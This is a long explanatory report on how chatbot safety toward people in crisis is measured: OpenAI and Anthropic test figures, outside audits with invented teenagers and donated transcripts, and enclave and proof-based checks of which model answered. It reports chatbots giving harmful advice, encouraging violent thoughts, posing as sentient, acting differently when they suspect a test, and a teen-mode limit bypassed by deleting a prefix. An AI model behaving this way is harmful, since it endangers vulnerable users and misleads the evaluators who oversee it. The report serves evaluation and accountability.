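OpenAI's traffic figures estimate how ChatGPT behaves with its actual users. Its test figures show how a model handles conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI says the test error rates don't represent average traffic, so the 91% score on suicide and self-harm does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of people in crisis.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains most clearly how test conversations differ from measurements of real traffic. The tests are close to a worst case because the conversations are usually very long and OpenAI puts bad replies from older models in the earlier turns, which the new model has to recover from. Traffic measurements capture changes in what users do, but they are imprecise when the company can only compare small groups before a launch. For example,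 if two groups each sent a million messages, each would have about 500 relevant ones. If one group got 10 bad replies and the other got 14, that 40% increase could easily be chance.

Choosing test cases that older models failed also affects comparisons between versions. On psychosis and mania, the October version produced about 90% fewer failures than the August version in the tests, but only 65% fewer in real traffic. A test built around the old model's weaknesses leaves the new one a lot of room to improve, and may contain few cases that would reveal weaknesses that only the new one has.

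Later system cards show how hard it is to follow one of these scores over time. The table gives the share of acceptable replies on self-harm in two kinds of test, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). In the simulated conversations, a program plays a user and responds to whatever the model says.

| Model | Standard test, March | Standard test, May | Simulated conversations, March | Simulated conversations, May |
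|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 87.4% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.3% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.5% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 87.8% | | 91.3% |

The scores for older models changed between the two cards. OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of each model and that results vary somewhat. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant was 0.9 points behind its predecessor in the simulated conversations, and in May the gap was 5.2 points.

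In May, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and found no statistically significant difference on self-harm. This is a reasonable way to judge one launch, but it can miss a series of small declines. The share of unacceptable replies in the simulated conversations rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the older scores, because outsiders could not have noticed the increase without them.

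OpenAI also checked live use at both launches and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The tests may exaggerate a weakness that rarely matters in practice, or the live check may have been too small to detect it. In both cards, OpenAI promised to investigate the differences between its tests and live measurements.

Another reason for the gap is that OpenAI runs the standard tests on the model alone, without the safeguards ChatGPT adds. A filter that blocks a bad reply therefore improves the traffic figure but not the test score. Both figures are useful, but a family whose relative used ChatGPT would care about the whole product.

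OpenAI's results for simulated conversations are also easy to misread because they give the share of the model's replies that were acceptable, not the share of conversations in which every reply was. If 91.3% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with ten replies has only a 40% chance of containing no failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share of conversations without a failure would be higher. Someone who wants to know how many people received a harmful reply needs that share.

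In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety tests. The company now calls its main measure the "safe completion rate". It advises against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test cases have changed.

### Risk that builds up over several conversations

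Counting messages works badly when no single message is alarming. Someone might write about despair on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that would look harmless from anybody else. A classifier that reads each message separately will not count the question, so a bad reply to it never enters the failure rate.

In May 2026, OpenAI described changes meant to help ChatGPT connect warning signs. One was the use of safety summaries, which carry earlier signs into later conversations. OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

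Like the 65% fall, these percentages are reported without a starting point, so a 50% improvement could take a model from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 might mean that most summaries contain a trivial slip, or that about five in six are perfect and the rest got the lowest possible score. A false summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal for as long as the summary lasts, and one that leaves out a threat could make a later question look innocent. OpenAI found that users in ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

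By September OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which the danger is apparent only from the wider context, both with and without these cross-conversation signals. It reported significant gains on all of these tests. Measuring this in real traffic would be harder because OpenAI would have to link one person's conversations over days or weeks, and temporary or deleted chats leave gaps.

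### What the other companies publish

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from three kinds of tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and 86% of the time in longer test conversations. Anthropic also took real conversations that had sometimes gone badly with older models, which users had shared through the feedback button, and had Opus 4.5 continue them from the middle. It responded appropriately 91% of the time.

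An older model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2% on single messages, 56% in longer conversations and 36% when it had to correct course in a conversation that had already gone wrong. If Anthropic had published only the single-message results, the two models would have looked almost equally safe.

Anthropic's figures don't measure rates in real conversations, and Anthropic ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's app. Those instructions can make a large difference. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how they responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changing the app's instructions had largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems. People who use the models through another company's app may not get those changes. In September, Anthropic reported mixed safety results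 for Mythos 5.1 and again found that the app's instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Google, Meta and Character.AI do not appear to have published comparable rates. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes what the company trained Gemini to do, such as encouraging people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm, but it does not show how often Gemini succeeds.

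### The criticism and the reply

The day after OpenAI released its figures, Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at the company, responded in a New York Times essay, which DT Next published in shortened form as *Moral hazard*. He called the release a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He wanted regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other safety data.

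In a critique from Georgetown Law (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials wrote that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations, or explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They added that OpenAI had not committed to updating the figures on a schedule and had warned that future figures might not be comparable. They also asked how independent the clinicians were and whether OpenAI would publish their evaluations.

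Adler's complaint about history is only partly right, because OpenAI did compare the August and October versions of GPT-5. But that comparison covers about seven weeks and gives no absolute rates. It also leaves out the months when many people were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI compared with the new model only on hard cases. Georgetown's worry about whether OpenAI would repeat its measurements has held up. OpenAI's system cards of November 2025 and of March and May 2026 include new test scores and some comments on live traffic but do not update the 0.15% or 0.05% figures.

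OpenAI can fairly reply that the events are rare, the estimates are uncertain, the conversations are private, and it would be foolish to keep a bad definition just to preserve a trend line. Rarity justifies publishing a margin of error, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing, because at OpenAI's own rate a billion messages would contain about 500,000 relevant ones, plenty for a quarterly estimate. The larger uncertainty is how many cases the classifier misses, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

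A company can improve its method and keep its results comparable over time. Government statisticians often run an old survey and a new one side by side for a while, so that readers can see how much of a change in the results comes from the new method. OpenAI could grade one sample of conversations under both taxonomies and publish both results.

Privacy justifies a company in withholding conversations, but not its definitions, its sample sizes, or the precision and recall of its classifiers. OpenAI already publishes regular aggregate data on how people use ChatGPT through a programme called OpenAI Signals, and says that privacy-protecting technology guards the content of messages. A company might reasonably keep some details of its self-harm taxonomy secret so that users can't learn to evade the classifier, but it could still show the full taxonomy to a few outside experts.

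Publishing estimates can also bring bad publicity, which the critics say little about. OpenAI released its estimates and got headlines about a million suicidal users, while companies that gave no figures avoided such headlines. Voluntary disclosure will tend to make the most open company look the most dangerous.

### Which of these figures could an outsider disprove?

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 0.15% or the 0.05% precisely. A survey could ask ChatGPT users whether they had told it about suicidal plans in the past week, but if the 0.15% is right, only about 15 of 10,000 respondents would have done so, and some of them would not admit it. Such a survey might reveal a tenfold error but not a twofold one.

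The 65% fall is even harder to contradict, because checking it requires the traffic from both periods, the graders and the taxonomy. Outsiders can't reproduce the 91% either, since OpenAI keeps the test conversations private. If a researcher wrote a different set of hard cases and found that the model handled only 70% of them well, OpenAI could truthfully answer that those cases were harder. The clinicians who did the ratings could contradict the 71% to 77% figure if they kept their notes and are free to talk.

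Outsiders can check some claims much more easily. Anthropic published its automated audit tool, Petri, and says that its 4.5 models did better on the tool's test for flattery and excessive agreement than all other leading models at the time. Anyone with access to the same models can run the test and challenge that ranking. Outsiders can also check the direct-answer rates that Stamatis and colleagues report for OpenAI's models, because the 30 questions are public and developers can use the models, at least until OpenAI withdraws them.

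Clinicians could write test conversations based on OpenAI's taxonomy without using any real user's words, and OpenAI could publish them with the grading instructions. OpenAI or its competitors might then train their models on the published conversations, which would gradually make the scores less informative, so somebody would have to keep writing new conversations.

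## Testing from outside with invented users and donated transcripts

Outsiders can gather evidence about a chatbot without the provider's help by opening accounts as invented users and recording the replies, or by collecting transcripts of past conversations from real users.

### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) is the best-known test with invented users. Researchers at this campaign group signed up to ChatGPT as three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on her weight, and a boy curious about drink and drugs. For each one, a researcher worked through a list of 20 prompts in a recorded conversation of up to two hours. Within two minutes, ChatGPT had given two of the three advice that the group judged harmful. When it refused a request, a simple pretext often changed its answer.

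The group's headline figure, that 53% of replies were harmful, comes from a separate test using the programming interface (API) that OpenAI sells to software developers. Researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies as harmful. None of these replies went to the teenagers' accounts, and in most cases nothing indicated to the model that the user was a child. At least one harmful reply came back for 36 of the 60 prompts through the API, compared with 45 in the app. The group suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make ChatGPT more compliant, but the longer conversations in the app could also explain the gap.

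The researchers sent those 36 prompts 720 times in total, and ChatGPT gave a harmful reply 638 times (89%). It gave none to the other 24 prompts. The overall rate of 53% mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind were on the list. With 30 of each, it would have been about 44%.

Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the recorded conversations, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders*. ChatGPT typically gave warnings and then detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI told CBS that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, but did not address the figures.

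### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, published a risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, which has a stronger design than the 2025 study. Testers ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before the launch, in July and early August, and again after it, more than 4,000 in all. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201.

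| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as telling the user to call 911 | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six replies and could be chance. The ten-point falls are less likely to be chance, but Common Sense acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not be the cause. Clinicians who read the replies judged much of their content sound. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed one.

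The testers also checked a process claim by OpenAI, which says that it notifies a linked parent when its systems detect a high-risk situation and aims to do so within an hour. They linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Two other accounts, which the testers used for weeks, produced four alerts, one of them three days late. Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

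OpenAI disputes this. In a statement in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and has since added this to its help pages. Common Sense replied that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but didn't say how many. The lack of alerts would be good evidence that they fail on new accounts if eight accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but weak evidence if only one had. Anyone could settle this by linking a dozen new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

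According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran these tests, which makes bias against OpenAI less likely.

### Simulated users

Human testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, so academic studies often simulate the user and have a language model judge the replies, as OpenAI does in its own tests. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested live products this way between May and July 2026 in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with six invented users who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0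 for general chatbots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, averaging 2.1 and 1.4, though each still showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of its conversations. Six experts approved the definitions used for these counts, but this does not show that the judging model applied them correctly.

Twenty turns is still much shorter than the relationships in the lawsuits. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 sessions per user. They collected at least six months of chatbot history from each of 22 volunteers, turned it into a profile of the person's concerns and way of writing, and had a small model play that person. The simulated user talked to an open model with a memory of earlier sessions. After 30 sessions, except in control runs, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some runs the user came back to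 the crisis later, and in others the user never mentioned it again.

After a crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's state less well than in the control runs, mostly because it recommended steps before the user was ready. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up on the crisis. A test that scores one reply at a time would miss most of this. The study's 14,256 simulations are variations on 22 histories, so they provide less evidence than that many independent cases would. The assistant was not a commercial product, so the results show how this kind of failure can arise, but not whether ChatGPT or Claude has it.

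### What test accounts miss

A new test account has no saved memory or months of earlier conversation, whereas the volunteers in Min and colleagues' study had a median of 364 sessions each. Testers also tend to keep conversations short. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with conditions such as psychosis and depression, who talked to nine chatbots for at most ten turns. Concerning behaviour still increased as the conversations went on. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) also reported that safeguards weakened in longer conversations. Short tests therefore probably understate the problem for heavy users.

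Simulated distress can bias the results in either direction. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclosed more than real ones, were easier to satisfy and gave more positive feedback. This made them easier for chatbots to handle, so a real person who only hints at a plan may get a worse reply than these tests predict. Weilnhammer and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their simulated users to provoke failures and ended each conversation once a failure occurred. Few real users try to provoke failures, so the study's failure rates could be higher than those in ordinary use.

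Test results also go out of date quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT about half a year later. Liao and colleagues call their results a snapshot, because companies update companion apps without publishing version numbers. A reader in December 2026 cannot tell whether Replika still runs the model Liao's team tested in June.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited, and clinicians who read a sample of the exchanges called only 1% of them clearly artificial. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest model in their study, averaging 1.02 on a scale where 1 is the best score. When Anthropic released it in 2025, the company reported that the model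 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the near-perfect score, if any, comes from such suspicion.

People at the company could recognise a test too. OpenAI told Engadget that its employees review all flagged content before alerting a parent. An employee who saw a new account containing only an escalating crisis might suspect that a researcher had created it.

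### Asking users for their transcripts

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by asking real users to donate past conversations. These users used the actual product, with their own history and memory, and did not know that a researcher would read the conversations.

In the European Union, people can use their right of access under the GDPR to get their chat history from the provider and give it to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users this way through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Elsewhere, donors can use ChatGPT's ordinary export function, which leaves out deleted chats.

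The largest study of harm in such histories is *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, after a program on each donor's computer removed names and other identifying details. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

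They then had Gemini score the same replies again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for the person asking. Advice to fast, for example, may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A tester with a new account would miss these failures. The profile may contain more than ChatGPT's memory held at the time, so in some cases ChatGPT may have lacked the relevant information rather than ignored it.

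No clinician scored the replies. One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific fault, such as unsafe advice on doses, in each of its 128 high-risk conversations, but nobody checked how many bad replies Gemini had missed. The study also has no information on whether anyone came to harm.

In simulations, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But in the donated histories, the high-risk share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. People may have asked ChatGPT more personal and difficult questions as they came to trust it. If so, the models could have improved on any fixed set of questions while the advice people received got worse.

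### Transcripts from people who were harmed

Some researchers look for donors who believe that a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 such people, many of them found through a support group. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers confirmed only 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts.

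These figures do not measure how often chatbots feed delusions, because the researchers left out logs that had no sign of them. The pool of donors is also small. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses 390,447 messages from 19 people and recruited from the same support group, so the two studies may largely describe the same people.

Such transcripts are more useful as test material. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) cut 589 excerpts from logs of this kind, gave newer models each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, and scored the next reply. Every model they tested endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had. But GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, also did much better the second time, showing delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, against 86.2% in the originals. The researchers had expected this because they had picked excerpts in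 which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad conversation usually turns out better. A provider that compared its new model with transcripts from a lawsuit would see a similar improvement even if the new model behaved the same as the old one.

In the same study, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% with the short excerpt to 41.1% when the researchers added the preceding 350 messages. They did not publish the longer versions because they could not reliably remove identifying details from so much text. Other researchers can therefore rerun the tests on the short excerpts but cannot check the effect of the added messages.

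### Who donates

Most people asked for their chats do not hand them over. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites research in which about 80% of people said they were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those did, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, also 27%, completed the study and donated their history.

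*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used the app for longer, told it more about themselves and reported lower well-being than the other Character.AI users in the study. A study of donated companion chats would therefore probably overstate the share of users who are struggling.

Donors may also choose which conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, warns about this bias. Conversations that people post publicly are probably the most selective of all, because people rarely post the ones they are most ashamed of. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. Software flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat,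 an earlier collection from people who let researchers log their chats in exchange for free access.

Complete histories avoid that problem, but they are hard to share with other researchers. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four chatbots but could release only their code and some mock data. Readers have to trust the researchers' account of the conversations, much as they would a provider's, although the researchers have less reason to make the chatbot look good.

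### From one failure to a rate

A single genuine transcript is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Some safeguards also work the same way for everyone, so one test, rather than a representative sample, can show how they behave. For example, Common Sense's testers found that a teenager could leave the homework mode a parent had set by deleting a short prefix from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

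Replies to people in crisis vary, and researchers can't use either method to measure how often they go wrong. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users have had a seriously harmful conversation. If those users are three times as likely as others to donate their chats, about 5.8% of donors will have had one. If they are a third as likely, perhaps because they are ashamed or too ill, about 0.7% of donors will have. Researchers could not tell from the donated chats alone which of these was true.

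Even a random sample would have to be very large. If OpenAI is right that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a panel of 1,252 people would include about two of them in any one week. To include 1,000, researchers would need about 670,000 people to donate their conversations.

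## Proving which model and which safeguards were running

A test result applies to private sessions only if users get the system that was tested, and they may not. OpenAI's standard tests leave out the filters that ChatGPT adds, Anthropic's system has passed some messages to a different model from the one named on the screen, and companion apps change without new version numbers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one answering everybody else.

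A provider could show which model and safeguards it used by running the model in sealed hardware, attaching a mathematical proof to each reply, or letting an auditor demand proof for a few replies chosen at random.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a program from the computer it runs on. The company that operates the computer should be unable to read or change anything inside, even though it controls the operating system. An enclave can show outsiders what it is running through a procedure called remote attestation:

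1. **Loading.** The operator starts the enclave from a software image, a file that contains the program that runs the model and any safeguards built into it.
2. **Measuring.** The hardware computes a hash of the image, called the measurement.
3. **Signing.** The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, using a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip. The report can also include a new public key that belongs to this enclave.
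4. **Checking.** The user's app checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with a published list of approved images. If both are right, the app encrypts the user's message with the enclave's key, so that only the program named in the report can read it.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that current Nvidia GPUs produce their own attestation reports and use hardware to encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the performance overhead at under 7% for a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training, also called weights), and near zero for one with 70 billion.

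### A safety test inside an enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to connect a test score to the model that users talk to. They assumed that the provider does not trust the auditor with its model, and that the auditor does not trust the provider with the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them.

Their protocol has three steps. In the first, which is optional, an enclave makes a compressed copy of the provider's model and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions. In the second, the provider and the auditor each check a new enclave's report, then send the enclave the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement of which model and test produced it. In the third, a user connects to an enclave that has loaded those statements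 and will not start if the provider loads a model with a different hash. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's message, the reply and the test score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The researchers tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to fit in memory, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic requests. On the toxic requests, the compressed model in the enclave produced toxic output 2.4% of the time, against 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, a difference of one reply in 500. On the multiple-choice questions, the compressed model got 51.4% right, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The signed statement from the first step would therefore prove which model the compressed copy came from, but not that the copy behaves like the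 original.

The paper's summary understates the cost of the enclave, giving it as 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The paper's detailed prices for 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) are $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 compares the last two, but the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. In the enclave, the model wrote 1.84 tokens a second, so a 200-token reply would have taken nearly two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times, and the survey's newer figures suggest that it could be much lower.

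None of the three benchmarks covers suicide or self-harm, but the protocol works with any test that a program can score. Clinicians could write crisis conversations and load them into the enclave encrypted, without ever showing them to the provider. The public would see the score and know which model it came from, and the provider could not train on the questions. Outsiders cannot check the companies' own test scores in this way.

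The design would need changes to run a product like ChatGPT. Each session starts in a fresh enclave with no stored data, so the model has no memory of earlier conversations. The signed statement would also have to cover the hidden text that such products add to the user's messages.

### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation is correct without seeing the private data used in it. It does not require trusting a chip maker. For a chatbot, the private data are mainly the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

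Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify a multiplication without redoing it. Suppose a provider claims that (1, 2; 3, 4) times (5, 6; 7, 8) is (19, 22; 43, 50), with semicolons separating the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and reduces each row of the second table to one number: 5×1 + 6×10 = 65 and 7×1 + 8×10 = 87. Multiplying the first table by these gives 1×65 + 2×87 = 239 and 3×65 + 4×87 = 543. Reducing the provider's answer in the same way gives 19×1 + 22×10 = 239 and 43×1 + 50×10 = 543, so it passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last figure would have been 553 and the check would have failed. For tables with thousands of rows and columns, this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the multiplication.

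The provider must commit to its answer before it knows the random numbers. If it knew they would be 1 and 10, it could change 43 to 53 and 50 to 49, and the check would still give 543. Proof systems prevent this by hashing the provider's tables and calculating the random numbers from the hash, so the provider cannot fit the tables to the numbers. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

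In this example the checker saw all the tables. To hide the weights, the provider publishes a commitment to them, which serves as the model's fingerprint, and mixes random values into everything it reveals afterwards. The checker can confirm that the mixed values satisfy the right equations but cannot recover the weights from them.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released as a research prototype in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system.

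| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove, against ordinary running | 72 to 94 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 140 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | At least 19 seconds |
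| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two slowdowns are hard to compare because each team used a different baseline. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for one disputed conversation but expensive for every message a large service handles. Sable suits models whose weights are already public, since about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve needs 39 minutes of preparation for each model, which covers about 16 million requests. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and at that rate one preparation would last about nine minutes.

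The length limit matters more for crisis conversations than the price. FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, including everything the user wrote earlier, while the lawsuits concern conversations that went on for months.

A second problem is that these systems prove a slightly different model from the one that companies run. Ordinary GPUs use rounded decimal arithmetic, which does not always give the same result, so both systems prove a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies from the ordinary model, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token, whereas chatbots usually pick with some randomness. A provider could therefore prove a reply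 it had sent to someone who later died only if it had served that person the provable version, or if it relied on FlashProve's looser checking rule. That rule allows departures from the first choice, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving that randomly sampled pieces of the original calculation were correct to within normal rounding error. The provider also commits to its hidden instructions, and every proof covers them. This would be useful in a case like the Adams estate's, where the hidden instructions are in dispute. But the design targets providers that cut costs by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable for detecting overcharging, but one altered sentence can matter in a conversation about suicide. Song, an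 independent researcher, has so far run full proofs only for small models and has not yet proved that the faster version keeps the weights secret.

### Random spot checks

A provider does not need to prove every reply if it cannot predict which ones it will have to prove. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system built on this idea. The provider first publishes a commitment to a full-precision reference version of its model. For each reply, it records the scores the running model gave to candidate tokens and sends the user a commitment to those scores. An auditor sends questions like any other user, waits for the replies, and only then identifies itself and demands proof.

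The provider must then prove how far its recorded scores were from those the reference model would have given. Small differences are normal because of rounding. If too many tokens show large differences, the auditor flags the reply.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the system would detect a provider secretly using a compressed version of its model or a smaller model. They set the threshold so that the system would flag at most about one in 100,000 honest replies. The table gives the share of dishonest replies the system detected across three sets of questions.

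| Model the provider claimed to run | Compressed version caught | Smaller model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3% to 9.7% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.3% to 3.6% | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2.0% to 5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% to 10.3% | Not tested |

The false-alarm rate is an estimate from a statistical model, because none of the few thousand honest replies they tested raised an alarm.

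An auditor who catches only 1% of dishonest replies can still expose a cheating provider by asking many questions. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each question has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, and 3,000 questions give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as writing the reply, but a large service would prove so few replies that this hardly matters.

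The paper presents the method as an alternative to GPU enclaves, which are available only on certain Nvidia chips. Companies such as Google and Amazon also use their own chips. But the prototype still depends on trusted hardware, because it produced its proofs inside an enclave on an Intel processor. A later version could use zero-knowledge proofs instead.

The 10% assumption is reasonable for a company that cheats to save money, but not for safety problems, which concern very few messages. Suppose a provider sends only messages about suicidal thoughts to a different model, and that these are 0.05% of the total, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT. If the auditor asks typical questions and catches 42% of the substitutions, it would need about 14,000 questions for a 95% chance of noticing. At a 1% detection rate, it would need about 600,000. Sending messages that sound like a crisis would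 be far more efficient, as long as the provider cannot tell them from real ones. The auditor would also have to allow for legitimate switches, such as routing these messages to a safer model, so the provider would need to declare and commit to its routing rules as well as its weights.

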